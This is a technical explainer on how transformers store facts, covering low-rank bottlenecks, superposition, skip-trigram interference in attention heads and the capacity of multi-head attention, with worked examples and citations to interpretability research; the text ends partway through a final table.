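# Low rank and interference in how transformers store facts

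## How a transformer looks up a fact, and what happens when a table is squeezed into few dimensions

Transformers are the neural networks behind nearly all current large language models. Training adjusts their weights, the numbers in their matrices, until they predict text well, and the weights come to store many facts, such as capitals, inventors and dates of birth. A fact here is a triple of a subject, a relation and an answer, such as France, capital, Paris. Facts take the most capacity to store when they can't be inferred from other facts. For example, the mayor's birthday can't be worked out from the birthdays of everyone else in town.

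The matrices that hold such facts have far fewer dimensions than there are items to distinguish. The facts therefore share directions, and recalling one also brings up a little of the others. Researchers call the sharing superposition and the unwanted recall interference or cross-talk. How few dimensions a matrix can have before recall fails depends a lot on what counts as recall. Two dimensions can be enough for any number of facts if the right answer only has to score highest, but it may be impossible to reduce the dimensions at all if every wrong answer has to score almost exactly zero.

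### From the question to the answer

A model given the prompt "The capital of France is" receives it as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda et al., 2021) uses a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens. The embedding matrix holds a vector of d numbers for each token, where d, the embedding dimension, ranges from hundreds in small models to tens of thousands in large ones. At each position in the text, the token's vector is the starting value of a running total called the residual stream. Every later layer reads from the stream and adds its result to it.

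A layer begins with attention, which moves information between positions. Several heads work in parallel, each with two matrices. The QK matrix scores every pair of positions, and these scores determine how much the head draws on each earlier position. The OV matrix turns the content of those positions into the vector that the head adds to the stream. Both are products of two thin matrices whose shared inner dimension is the head dimension, often only 64 or 128. The MLP then processes each position separately. It is a two-layer network that typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. After the last layer, the unembedding matrix, which holds another vector for every token, takes the dot product of each vector with the stream at the last position. These dot products are the scores of the possible next tokens, and softmax turns them into probabilities.

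| Step | What it does | Width, against a vocabulary of about 50,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding | turns each token into a vector | d |
| QK matrix of a head | weights the earlier positions | often 64 or 128 |
| OV matrix of a head | turns their content into an output | often 64 or 128 |
| MLP | transforms the vector at one position | d in and out, about 4d between |
| Unembedding | scores every token as the next one | d |

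In the largest models, the MLP's hidden layer can have more neurons than the vocabulary has tokens, but the MLP's input and output still have only d dimensions. The unembedding also reads from d dimensions, so the output scores can vary across prompts in at most d independent directions.

Lv, Chen and Zhang (2024), in *Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models*, traced this path in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model with 12 layers of 12 heads. They put 15 countries into 15 differently worded prompts about capitals. They then replaced the output of one head at a time with its average over all the prompts and measured how far the score of the right capital fell. It fell most for two heads, one in layer 9 and one in layer 10. Both drew mainly on the country's name and carried it to the last position. The head in layer 9 also did some of the lookup. Applying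 its OV matrix to the bare embedding of a country put correct capitals among the five highest-scoring tokens. The MLP of layer 10 then shifted the scores so that the capital scored above the country for the first time.

How that MLP did so is less certain. Its output was nearly perpendicular to the unembedding vectors of both the country and the capital. Lv and colleagues used a regression to remove what the MLP had passed on from the heads, then projected the remainder onto the plane of those two vectors. The projection pointed close to the direction from the country to the capital, with a cosine of 0.946. A random direction in the plane would come that close about one time in ten, so this is limited evidence, though the same test on GPT-2 large gave 0.821.

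In the usual account of larger models, described in *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models* (2026), information about the subject gathers at the last token of its name, attention carries the relation to later positions, and attention then retrieves the answer that the MLPs supplied. *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg, 2026) found that accounts assigning a fact to a particular MLP layer are too simple. For 2,000 prompts on each of two models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, the researchers looked for a smallest set of layers that the subject's vector has to pass through to produce the right answer, while they fed the other layers data about a different subject. The sets averaged about six steps in Llama and eight in Qwen, counting the embedding, and often skipped layers. In about four cases out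 of five, the researchers also found a different, longer set that worked. It is unknown whether the models use these alternative sets in ordinary operation.

A single table in a single matrix is therefore an idealisation, but it is still useful because every layer on these routes passes information through the same narrow widths.

### The rank of a list of facts

The rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions among its rows, that is, the size of the largest set of rows in which none is a weighted sum of the others. A multiplication table has rank 1 however large it is, because every row is a multiple of the first. A table of unrelated facts has no such economy. Give it one row for each of N countries and one column for each of their N capitals, in the same order, and write 1 for the right capital and 0 for the rest. The result is the identity matrix, with 1s down the diagonal.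 Each row has its 1 in a column where all the others have 0, so no combination of other rows can produce it, and the rank is N. (Where several questions share an answer, the rank is the number of distinct answers.)

The rank of a product of two matrices cannot exceed their shared inner dimension. Elhage and colleagues point out that one head's OV matrix, expanded into a map from input tokens to output tokens, is a table of 50,000 by 50,000, or 2.5 billion entries. If the head has width 64, the table's rank is at most 64. The low-rank bottleneck arises when a table with many independent rows has to be represented by a matrix with few.

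Measured by squared error, a table of N facts loses almost everything when its rank r is much smaller than N. The identity matrix leaves every direction at full length, while a table of rank r sends at least N − r perpendicular directions to zero. Each of these adds 1 to the squared error, so the total is at least N − r. Keeping r of the 1s on the diagonal and setting the rest to zero achieves this minimum. For 1,000 facts and a width of 64, the smallest possible error is 936 out of 1,000, so the table appears to have lost 94 per cent of its facts.

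A table squeezed into few dimensions can still hold every fact. For example, n questions can be represented by n unit vectors spaced equally around a circle, with each answer given the same vector as its question. An answer's score is its dot product with the question, which is the cosine of the angle between them. Because the vectors have only two coordinates, the n × n table of scores has rank 2. In each row, the right answer scores 1 and every other answer scores less, so picking the highest score gives the right answer for any n.

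Multiplied by 2/n, this table is also among the best rank-2 approximations of the identity matrix, with a squared error of n − 2. The table that keeps two of the 1s and sets everything else to zero has the same squared error, but it answers only two questions, while the first table answers all n. Squared error can also mislead about trained models. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) reviews experiments on factual recall in which the weakest directions of a weight matrix encoded a wrong answer of the right type, so deleting them, which lowered the matrix's rank, raised accuracy.

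As more facts are placed on the circle, the margin between the right answer's score and its nearest competitor's shrinks. That competitor is one step round the circle, so with n facts the margin is 1 − cos(2π/n), or roughly 20/n² when n is large. It is about 0.29 for 8 facts and 0.002 for 100. Softmax turns differences between scores into ratios between probabilities, so at 100 facts the right answer is only 0.2 per cent likelier than either neighbour. Multiplying all the scores by 1,000 raises that ratio to about seven to one, but it also multiplies any noise in them by 1,000. Rounding can also erase the margin. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit number format, values just below 1 are about 0.004 apart, so with 1,000 facts the right answer and its nine nearest neighbours on each side all round to the same score.

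The circle construction also assumes that we can place the vectors freely. In a language model, the vector for "Paris" has to work for many relations besides this one. Separate thresholds apply to how many pairs a matrix can hold when its vectors are in general position.

### How many dimensions small errors need

A low-rank copy of the table may be required to match every entry to within some error ε, a standard between an exact copy and one that only ranks the answers correctly. *The Approximate Rank of a Matrix and its Algorithmic Applications* (Alon, Lee and colleagues, 2013) defines the ε-rank of a matrix as the lowest rank that meets this standard. For the identity matrix, the right answer must score within ε of 1, and the cross-talk from any one other fact must be at most ε in size.

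Random vectors can keep the overlap between facts small. Suppose each of N facts has a vector of k coordinates, each chosen independently to be +1/√k or −1/√k with equal probability. The dot product of a vector with itself is 1. Its dot product with any other vector averages zero and has a typical size of 1/√k. The chance that a given pair has a dot product larger than ε in absolute value is at most 2·exp(−kε²/2). There are fewer than N²/2 pairs, so once k exceeds 4·ln(N)/ε², the expected number of pairs above this limit is less than one, and at least one choice of vectors must have none. The Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, a result on random projection, has the same dependence on log N and ε.

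With ε = 0.1, this method needs about 5,500 dimensions for a million facts and about 8,300 for a billion, so a thousand times as many facts require about 50% more dimensions. Halving ε quadruples the number of dimensions needed.

No other placement can do much better than a random one. *Perturbed Identity Matrices Have High Rank* (Alon, 2009) proves that if an n × n table has diagonal entries of absolute value at least 1/2 and other entries of absolute value at most ε, with ε between 1/(2√n) and 1/4, then its rank is at least a constant times log n/(ε²·log(1/ε)). This matches the number of dimensions random placement needs, except for the factor log(1/ε). The theorem doesn't specify the constant, so it shows how the number of dimensions must grow but not how many a given model needs.

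Part of the proof bounds the rank r of a symmetric n × n table with 1s on its diagonal and entries of absolute value at most ε elsewhere. The eigenvalues add up to n, because the diagonal entries do. At most r eigenvalues are nonzero, so their squares add up to at least n²/r. The squares of the eigenvalues also add up to the sum of all the squared entries, which is at most n + n(n − 1)ε². Hence r is at least n/(1 + (n − 1)ε²).

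For a million facts and ε = 0.001, the eigenvalue bound gives a minimum rank of more than 500,000. For ε = 0.1, it gives only about 100, and stays there as more facts are added. Alon recovers the missing log n factor by raising every entry of the table to the power k. The 1s stay the same, the cross-talk shrinks from ε to εᵏ, and the rank grows by at most a known amount. Applying the eigenvalue bound to part of this new table then gives a stronger bound on the rank of the original. If no off-diagonal entry exceeds 1/n, the table has full rank, so no dimensions can be saved.

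The circle is consistent with this. Neighbours on the circle overlap almost completely, far beyond an ε of 1/4, and it works only because the right answer just has to score highest in a ranking, however large the wrong scores are. The size of the wrong scores does matter when a model has to combine the recalled scores with other information or compute further with them.

### Networks that find these arrangements by themselves

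The idea that neural networks exploit such overlaps was in circulation before 2022, but its standard demonstration is by Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*. They trained a very small network to pass n numbers through m dimensions, with m smaller than n, and to give them back:

x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Here x is the list of n numbers, W is an m × n matrix, b is a list of constants called biases, and ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. Each number in x represents a feature, a property that an input may have. It is zero with probability S, the sparsity, and otherwise lies between 0 and 1. The product WᵀW is an n × n table of rank at most m, and training pushes the network to reproduce its input. This is again the problem of approximating the identity matrix at low rank, except that gradient descent now chooses the vectors and the ReLU can then remove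 some of the error.

"Toy Models of Superposition" opens with a network that has two dimensions to represent five features of unequal importance. When the features were active nearly all the time, the network stored the two most important ones in a dimension each and dropped the other three. At 80 per cent sparsity, meaning that each feature was zero 80 per cent of the time, it stored four features as two pairs of opposite vectors. At 90 per cent, it stored all five as the corners of a pentagon.

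Without the ReLU, the network is linear and keeps only its m most important features at any sparsity. Elhage and colleagues explain the difference by splitting the loss into a term that falls as the network represents more features and a term that grows with the squared overlap between them. In the linear network, the second term cancels the benefit of representing an extra feature. With a ReLU and only one feature active, negative overlaps don't add to the loss because the ReLU sets them to zero. A slightly negative bias lets the ReLU remove small positive overlaps too.

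The pentagon is the circle with n = 5. When one feature is fully active, its two neighbours receive 0.31 and the two far corners receive −0.81. Subtracting 0.31 from every score and applying the ReLU leaves only the active feature, with a score of 0.69. This score is the margin, and dividing by it restores the score to 1. If features are either fully on or off, and only one is on at a time, two dimensions and a ReLU can therefore reproduce the identity matrix exactly for any n. However, the margin shrinks as n grows, and with 100 features, dividing by it multiplies every small disturbance by about 500.

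Sparsity matters because two features stored as opposite vectors cancel when both are active, and the network recovers neither. At 90 per cent sparsity, a given pair is active together in one input out of a hundred, and the gain from storing more features outweighs the loss. Elhage and colleagues wrote that it was very unclear what carries over to real networks.

Some of the toy model's behavior seems to carry over to large language models. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) reports that the overlap between their representation vectors shrinks as 1/√m, where m is the width, as it would for random directions. *Emergent phases of superposition* (Guo, Liu and Gore, 2026) studies the toy model at larger sizes, with 10,000 equally important features, of which 50 were active on average. In a narrow network, the features split into two groups, one with substantial vectors and one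 with almost none, although nothing in the data distinguished them. As the width grew, more features gained substantial vectors, until all of them had one at a critical width.

That critical width grows roughly as E·log(n/E), where E is the number of features active at once, because of cross-talk. In the paper's approximation, the variance of the cross-talk on a feature is the product of the number of active features, their mean squared strength, and the smallest possible average squared overlap of r vectors in m dimensions, which is (r − m)/(m(r − 1)). (The sum over eigenvalues in Alon's proof also gives this last expression.) Since the variance is proportional to the number of active features, the typical disturbance with 50 active is about seven times what a single one causes. When some features occurred more often than others, the frequent ones were more likely to get a vector, and the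 network needed more width before the rarest got theirs.

Unlike the features in these experiments, which recur in many inputs and combinations, a fact such as a birthday is closer to a single training example that the network has to memorize. Henighan, Carter and colleagues (2023), in *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent*, trained the same kind of network, with two hidden dimensions, on a limited number T of examples. Each example was built from 10,000 features that were zero 99.9 per cent of the time, and all examples were scaled to equal length. When T was small, the feature vectors had no apparent pattern, but the example vectors formed a regular polygon with T corners.

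Training had in effect produced the circle again. Henighan and colleagues note that this network can memorise any number of examples in two dimensions if it has unlimited numerical precision and the examples are perpendicular to one another and of equal length. When trained on many examples, the network instead stored five of the underlying features as a pentagon and largely ignored the rest. The error on new data rose and then fell between the two regimes.

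Adam Jermyn, an independent researcher, repeated the experiment at the team's invitation and found the same regimes but different boundaries. The switch to features came at 20,000 examples instead of 5,000, and neither Jermyn nor the team could explain the difference. Jermyn also tried a set of 30,000 in which one example appeared five times. This was enough repetition for that example to occupy one corner of the pentagon, with ordinary features at the other four. Memorised items and general features can therefore compete for the same few dimensions.

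### Two meanings of "sparse"

In the toy models, "sparse" means that few features are active at any one time. Real models appear to be very sparse in this sense. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) broke the residual stream of Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial language model, into sums of learned directions. Their largest dictionary had about 34 million directions, though about 65 per cent of them were never active in a sample of ten million tokens. On average, fewer than 300 were active per token. This sparsity limits how much cross-talk builds up in a single recall.

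Work on hallucination also uses the word "sparse", to mean that few of the plausible claims are true. Guo and Li (2026), in *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality*, consider a large set of plausible claims, of which a small random subset is true, and a model that must identify the true ones. *Learning Rules, Memorizing Facts* (2026) uses "sparse regime" for the case where the n true facts are a small fraction of the N candidate claims.

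The number of facts active at once and the number of plausible false claims can vary independently. For example, the birthdays of 1,000 people, with 365 possible days each, give 365,000 plausible claims, of which 1,000 are true, whether a model recalls one birthday at a time or fifty. If overlap in storage lifts one false claim in a thousand high enough to pass for true, 364 false birthdays pass alongside the 1,000 real ones. If the claims also include the year of birth, anywhere within a century, there are still 1,000 truths to store and no more facts are active at once, but about 36,500 false claims pass at the same error rate.

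## An attention head that confuses "keep in mind" with "keep at bay"

Interference between stored phrases appears even in transformers with one attention layer and no MLP. Elhage and colleagues trained such models for "A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" and multiplied out each head's matrices to see which tokens it connected. Most heads did a lot of copying, but they also stored fragments of phrases. For example, if "Israel" had appeared earlier and the current token was "K", one model raised the score of "nes", as in "Knesset", Israel's parliament. The researchers call this pattern a skip-trigram. It links an earlier token A, the current token B and the next token C, with any amount of text between A and B.

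A head stores a skip-trigram in two parts. Its QK matrix sets how much the current token B attends to an earlier token A, and its OV matrix sets how much A then adds to the score of each possible next token C. For a fixed A, the head adds a(B) × o(C) to the score of C, where a(B) is the attention weight and o(C) is the entry for C in A's row of the expanded OV table. Changing B therefore scales A's contributions to every C by the same factor.

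Elhage and colleagues illustrate the resulting error with "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay". Suppose that, after "keep", a model should add 4 to the score of "mind" when the current token is "in", add 4 to "bay" when it is "at", and add nothing else. This table has rank 2. The head can only produce a table of products, in which each row is a multiple of the other, so its rank is 1. With o(mind) = 8 and o(bay) = 6, the head gives:

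| Current token, after "keep" | Added to "mind" | Added to "bay" |
|---|---|---|
| "in" (attention 0.5) | 4 (wanted: 4) | 3 (wanted: 0) |
| "at" (attention 0.25) | 2 (wanted: 0) | 1.5 (wanted: 4) |

"Keep in bay" and "keep at mind" are both more likely now. Raising a word's score by 3 multiplies its odds relative to an unaffected word by about 20.

The head also ranks one of the phrases wrongly, and no choice of numbers avoids this. "Mind" leads "bay" by a(B) × (o(mind) − o(bay)). Attention weights are never negative, so "bay" can't overtake "mind" when "in" changes to "at". Making the head wider doesn't help either, because "keep" still has only one row in the OV table. (The output layer can also tie words' scores together, when their vectors form a parallelogram, but here the tie is in the head.)

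Elhage and colleagues often found errors of this kind. They think the shared storage is probably a good tradeoff for the model overall, though also a bug in some sense.

### How a layer can avoid the error

Two heads solve the problem if one attends to "keep" only from "in" and raises "mind", while the other attends to "keep" only from "at" and raises "bay". Each head adds a table of rank 1, and the sum has rank 2. An exact table for n such phrases would need n heads of this kind. If the right word only has to score highest, two heads are enough for any n. The circle from the previous section works here too, but the points must fit on a quarter of it because attention weights can't be negative. The margins again shrink as n grows.

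The direct path from the current token's embedding to the unembedding can also help. Suppose it adds 2 to "mind" after "in" and 2 to "bay" after "at". After "in", "mind" then scores 6 and "bay" scores 3. After "at", "bay" scores 3.5 and "mind" scores 2, so the model ranks the correct word first in both phrases. However, "keep" still adds 3 to "bay" after "in", and the direct path adds its 2 even in texts where "keep" never appeared. *Memorization in Attention-only Transformers* (2024) treats the direct path as an extra head of width d that always attends to the current token. In its construction, this saves d divided by the head dimension heads, or 12 heads if d is 768 and each head is 64 wide.

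Competition for attention offers a more exact solution. A head's attention weights add up to 1, so attending more to one token means attending less to the others. The experiments in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — May 2023* (2023) used small one-layer models and random sequences in which certain skip-trigrams with the same first token appeared unusually often. When these skip-trigrams outnumbered the heads, the models spread each one over at least two heads.

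Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — July 2023* (2023) explains how two heads can store many such phrases with no error. For "keep", the first head always attends to the current token and raises the logit of the word that would complete the phrase, so "in" raises "mind" and "at" raises "bay". The second head attends to "keep" if it is present and then adds nothing. If "keep" is absent, the second head attends to the current token and subtracts exactly what the first head added, so the boost remains only after "keep". In the trained models, each head instead handled a subset of the phrases.

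This solution also shows why a one-layer model isn't simply a set of skip-trigrams. "Keep" adds nothing to any score itself, but it changes the result by drawing attention away from another token. Such effects let a model do things that no sum of skip-trigrams can. Suppose each text consists of "red" or "blue", then "up" or "down", then an equals sign. The next token is "yes" after "red up" and "blue down", and "no" after "red down" and "blue up". If each earlier word added a fixed amount to the lead of "yes" over "no", the amounts for "red" and "up" would need a positive sum, and so would those for "blue" and "down". The sum of all four would then be positive. But the two "no" pairs would each need a negative sum, so the same total would also have to be negative, which is impossible.

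Two heads can solve the task. The first attends to "blue" whenever it is present and adds nothing to the output. Otherwise it attends to the second word, and makes "yes" more likely if that word is "up" and "no" more likely if it is "down". The second head does the same with "red" in place of "blue" and the two answers swapped. Knowing a head's skip-trigrams therefore isn't enough to predict its output, because one skip-trigram can block another.

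The skip-trigram description can be defended on the grounds that it was never meant to treat the patterns within a head as independent. They compete for attention, but their listed strengths are still meaningful. Elhage and colleagues note that the attention pattern depends on all the earlier tokens, through the softmax. The products in the table above are therefore exact for given attention weights, but the weights can change with the rest of the text.

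### The rank of a whole database

*Paying Attention to Facts* (Wong, 2025) extends the rank argument from one word to a whole database. The facts form a three-way table, or tensor, with a cell for every combination of subject, relation and answer. A cell contains 1 if the combination is a fact and 0 if it isn't. The "keep" table is one slice of such a tensor, with "keep" as the subject and "in" and "at" as relations. In the simplest tensors, each cell is the product of one number for the subject, one for the relation and one for the answer. A tensor's rank is the smallest number of these simple tensors that add up to it.

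Computing this rank is NP-hard, so no efficient general method is known, but Wong gives an upper bound, which is the smaller of two totals. The first adds up the number of distinct answers to each relation, and the second adds up the number of distinct answers for each subject. Wong's example has eight facts: where Astrid, Bernard and Colin were born, where they live, and the currencies of Malaysia and Singapore. The bound is 6, because each of the three relations has two different answers. The true rank is 5. Bernard and Colin live where they were born, so the birthplace table equals the residence table plus a correction for Astrid. The residences need two simple tensors, the correction needs one, and the currencies need two.

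An attention layer also defines a tensor, made up of its scores for every answer to every pair of subject and relation. Its rank is at most

d + (number of heads) × (OV width) × (number of relations).

The direct path contributes at most d to the rank, and each head contributes at most its OV width for each relation. Wong also estimates, without proof, that the rank is usually at least d + (number of heads) × (OV width). The estimate assumes that every head contributes to at least one relation and that the heads and the direct path overlap as little as possible. For a layer with d = 768 and 12 heads of width 64, the estimate is 1,536. The width of the keys and queries appears in neither formula, though it limits which pairs of tokens a head can distinguish.

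Comparing the two ranks gives only a rough guide to whether a layer can memorise a database, partly because a head can split its attention between the subject and the relation. In another of Wong's examples, a head with an OV matrix of rank 2 stores the birthplaces and residences of all three people, although these facts have rank 3. It attends equally to the person and the relation. Bernard's name adds 2 to Singapore, Colin's adds 2 to Malaysia, and Astrid's adds nothing. "Born in" adds 1 to Singapore and "lives in" adds 1 to Malaysia. The relation therefore determines the answers for Astrid, but is outweighed by the names for Bernard and Colin. The head would also give Singapore as the birthplace of anyone else without an entry, which would be a spurious association.

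The other reason is that the right answer only has to score highest, and rank 2 can be enough for that, as on the circle. To see how much this matters in practice, Wong generated 548 random databases of at most 200 facts and 364 attention layer designs, with one to four heads and no dimension above 6. Wong then trained 3,947 random pairings of a layer and a database for up to 2,000 passes through the data. When the highest score counted as the answer, layers with an estimated rank of up to 10 memorised databases whose rank bound was 80.

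The highest database rank that a layer could memorise fell as the test became stricter. When the right answer had to have a probability of at least 0.75, layers could memorise databases of about three to four times their own rank. At 0.95, they could manage only one to two times their rank. At 0.99, they failed even on databases of lower rank than their own, though longer training might have helped. Widening the OV matrices raised accuracy more than widening the QK matrices by the same amount, so moving parameters from QK to OV added capacity without enlarging the model.

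These experiments used tiny layers without MLPs, and Wong leaves open whether the results carry over to larger models. They also tested only questions that have an answer. Wong shows what such a test can miss, using five facts with different subjects and relations but the same answer. The tensor of these facts has rank 5, but a rank-1 layer passes the test by giving that answer to every prompt. The layer would also answer nonsensical questions such as "Where is Malaysia born?" the same way, which Wong connects to hallucination.

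### Heads that share functions in larger models

Elhage and colleagues didn't measure how much skip-trigram errors hurt a model's performance, and they left open whether larger models make them too. Later research has mostly examined whether heads in larger models share several functions. Anthropic's researchers call one form of this attention-head superposition, in which a layer stores more attention patterns than it has heads. They thought they had first seen it in toy models with skip-trigrams, but were no longer certain once they understood the two-head solution.

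Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) presents another toy model, in which researchers generated data with five heads, each with its own attention patterns and OV matrix, and trained a model to combine them into two. When they plotted how strongly the model used each of its two heads for each of the original five, the arrangement strongly resembled those in "Toy Models of Superposition". This arrangement appeared only when the OV matrices were sparse, with mostly zero entries.

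The evidence from trained language models is less direct. In *Progress on Attention*, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues approximated attention layers of an 18-layer model with 100,000 learned features, each of which could combine the attention patterns of several heads. When they restricted each feature to one head, they usually needed two to four times as many active features to reach the same error. The restricted features also attended more often between seemingly unrelated tokens. The results made the researchers moderately more confident in superposition, though they call them preliminary. They also found signs that models spread attention features over several layers.

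*Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces Lorsa, a method that replaces an attention layer with thousands of simpler heads. Each head has an OV matrix of rank 1, so it writes in only one direction. In Pythia-160M, a small open model, about 6,000 Lorsa heads replaced the 12 original heads in each layer, with 64 active per token. In Llama 3.1 8B, about 32,000 replaced 32, with 128 active.

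The researchers then traced the Lorsa heads in Pythia back to the original ones. About half came mainly from a single original head, a quarter from two and the rest from three or more, though elsewhere the paper gives the share that came from several heads as only about 25 per cent. Some Lorsa heads have very specific functions. For the prompt "36+62=", three heads in Llama together identify the first number. One responds to numbers from 27 to 43, another to those ending in 4, 5 or 6, and the third to those ending in 6, 7 or 8, so only 36 fits all three.

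Lorsa doesn't separate everything. Groups of its heads share QK matrices because narrower matrices made the approximation much worse. Most of its heads are also inactive. He, Wang and colleagues (2026) presented a later version of the paper under the same title at the International Conference on Learning Representations. It also describes heads that continue repeated text character by character instead of token by token.

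*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) splits the weights themselves into matrices of rank 1, chosen so that only a few are needed for any given input. In a four-layer model with 67 million parameters, the matrices from the attention layers typically spanned several heads. If a model spreads "keep in mind" across heads like this, what "keep" contributes through each head is still limited to rank 1, but its contribution through the whole layer is not.

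## How many token pairs attention can tell apart

The skip-trigram errors arise in a head's output. The QK matrix, which determines where the head attends, has equally low rank, and this limits how well the head can pick out the right earlier token. *Low-Rank Bottleneck in Multi-head Attention Models* (Bhojanapalli, Yun and colleagues, 2020) named this limit and proved a theorem about one head reading n tokens with linearly independent embeddings. If the queries and keys have at least n dimensions, then for every attention pattern whose entries are all positive, some choice of weights produces it. With fewer than n dimensions, there are sequences and patterns for which no weights work.

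The first half of the theorem holds because the head gives each token its own coordinate, which lets the QK matrix set all n² scores freely. One example proves the second half. If two tokens have the one-dimensional embeddings 1 and 0, every score for the second token's query is 0, so the second token attends equally to both tokens whatever the weights are.

By convention, the number of heads times their width equals d, so adding heads makes each one narrower. BERT-large, a Google language model, has d = 1,024 and was trained mostly on sequences of 128 tokens. With more than 8 heads, each head is narrower than 128, which is below the theorem's threshold. On SQuAD, a reading comprehension test, BERT-large scored 90.9 with 8 heads and 90.5 with 32. Bhojanapalli and colleagues proposed setting the head width to the sequence length and choosing the number of heads separately. With 32 heads of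 width 128, a model with d = 512 and slightly fewer parameters scored 91.0.

The theorem's condition is stricter than a model needs, since a head rarely has to produce every possible pattern. *Quality over Quantity in Attention Layers* (Amsel, Yehudai and Bruna, 2025) points out that the theorem implies nothing about what several narrow heads can do together. It also cites a proof that a width of order log n is enough for any sparse pattern. In one of the 2020 experiments, heads of width 32 improved language modelling on sequences of up to 256 tokens, so meeting the theorem's condition can't explain that gain.

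Most later models didn't adopt the proposal. Amsel and colleagues report that most models still use a width of 64 to 128, although d grew from 512 in the original transformer to 8,192 in LLaMA. Libraries such as PyTorch hard-code the old convention. Making the width match the sequence length would also make little sense for texts longer than d tokens, because the QK matrix is d × d and its rank can't exceed d.

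### Counting relations instead of patterns

*A Capacity-Based Rationale for Multi-Head Attention* (Adler, 2025) studies a task closer to storing facts. The m tokens of a vocabulary form a directed graph with m′ edges. An edge from "France" to "Paris" means "France" should attend to "Paris" whenever both are present. Given any selection of the tokens, the attention layer has to find all the edges among them. The layer is limited by its total key dimension D, the number of heads times the width of each head's keys. In the simplest version, the layer marks a pair as an edge if any head scores the pair above a fixed threshold.

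A counting argument shows how large D must be. The query and key matrices contain 2dD numbers. If each carries b bits, they have at most 2^(2bdD) possible settings, apart from the threshold. Every graph needs a different setting, so D must be at least of order

(m′/d) × log(m²/m′).

Adler proves the same bound for weights of unlimited precision, as long as their size is bounded and a fixed margin separates edges from non-edges.

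The bound requires the embeddings to be the same for every graph. Adler writes that it still applies to learned embeddings, but this can be true only if training fixes them before the graph is chosen. If the embeddings were trained for one graph, each could contain a label for its own token and another for that token's target. A single head with width of order log m could then match the labels.

### Random signatures

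Adler also constructs weights that come close to the bound. Suppose each token has exactly one target and is the target of exactly one token, and that d = m, so every token has its own dimension. Each token gets a random signature of k numbers, each +1 or −1. A token's key is its own signature, and its query is its target's signature.

The right pair then scores exactly k, while a wrong pair's score has a typical size of √k. Apart from their scale, these signatures are the random vectors from the first section. By the same argument with ε = 1/2, some choice of signatures keeps every wrong pair's score below a threshold of k/2 when k = 16 ln m. For 50,000 tokens, a width of about 173 in a single head is enough.

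When d is smaller than m, the embeddings overlap, so the head can't cleanly isolate a token's identity. Its query for "France" contains the signature of "Paris" plus a little of the signature of every other target the head handles. The amount of each signature depends on how much that target's source overlaps with "France". Keys contain a similar mixture. For example, if "Spain" overlaps with "France" by 0.3 and "Madrid" with "Paris" by 0.3, "Madrid" scores about 0.6k for "France". This is above the threshold, so the head produces a spurious association between "France" and "Madrid".

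Adler's proof uses random embeddings, which typically overlap by only about 1/√d. If a head handles B tokens, these overlaps add up to noise of about (B/d) × √k in each score, or √(log m) times as much for the worst pair.

More heads therefore help even if no token has more than one target. Suppose the number of heads doubles while D stays fixed. Each head is half as wide, so the signal halves. But each head handles half as many tokens, and the noise falls by a factor of 2√2, so the signal-to-noise ratio rises by a factor of √2.

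This gain stops when each head handles about d tokens, because overlaps between the signatures then matter as much as overlaps between the embeddings. With m/d heads whose widths are each of order log m, the total width is of order (m/d) log m, which matches the lower bound up to a constant factor. A single head would need width of order (m/d)² log m in this design, although Adler doesn't rule out better single-head designs.

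For this to work, the layer must also take the highest score across heads, or do something with a similar effect, such as applying softmax within each head. Adding the scores would make the heads equivalent to one wide head, with all of its noise. Adler cites GPT-2 training experiments by Zhong and colleagues in which merging heads made ordinary attention worse but improved a version without softmax.

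### What trained layers achieved

Adler then trained query and key matrices on this task, using fixed random embeddings. The main experiments used 64 to 512 tokens, 16 to 64 dimensions and 1 to 64 heads. A layer passed if its F1 score, which penalises both missed and false edges, averaged at least 0.99. Scores rose from failing to passing within a narrow range of D. The smallest D that passed was about 1.19 × (m log m)/d, and this formula explained 94 per cent of the variation.

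The best number of heads rose roughly in proportion to m/d, and the heads were narrow, with a median width of 11. A single head often failed at every D tested. Rank explains some of these failures, since widening one head beyond d adds nothing. When Adler gave each token several targets, the required D tracked the number of edges rather than the number of tokens.

Several heads also had an advantage in more realistic versions. With softmax, the jump came at a larger D, as the theory suggests. Softmax attention divides scores by √k, so the right token's lead over the others grows only as √k. To outweigh all the other tokens in the text, this lead has to be of order log m, which requires a width of order (log m)². Adler leaves open whether the extra logarithm is necessary. The softmax proof also requires texts that are long compared with the number of heads, because even heads that aren't responsible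 for the current token have to attend somewhere.

In another version, the layer had to return a vector belonging to the target. With 64 tokens in 16 dimensions, one head kept making large errors while four or more did well. In 32 dimensions, the tokens overlapped less, and one head sometimes beat sixteen very narrow ones.

Adler's most realistic test used a complete transformer block with an MLP and frozen GPT-2 embeddings for 6,144 common tokens. The block had to memorise a random target for each token. It then received 16 pairs of tokens, each pair summed into one vector, and had to find the pair containing the target and output the other token. Everything it needed was in one position, so it didn't have to attend to several at once.

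With several heads, accuracy was close to perfect at D = 512. With one head and D of at least 256, some runs collapsed to almost zero and the rest stalled at about 81 per cent. The collapses suggest that a single head is also harder to train, so the accuracy gap doesn't measure capacity alone. Using too many heads also reduced accuracy at D = 64, where eight heads of width 8 were too narrow.

For this task, (m/d) × ln m is about 70, far less than the D at which accuracy levelled off. The softmax version, with its extra logarithm, gives about 610, which is closer, but the constant factor in both formulas is unknown for such a block.

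### The formula at the size of GPT-2

GPT-2 small has d = 768 and 12 heads of width 64 in each layer, so its total key dimension per layer is also 768. The table shows how large a total key dimension one layer would need to be able to store 50,000 arbitrary relations among 50,000 tokens, one per token on average. The last two rows set the unknown constant to 1.

| Estimate | Total key dimension needed |
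|---|---|
| Counting bound, 16 bits per weight | about 35 |
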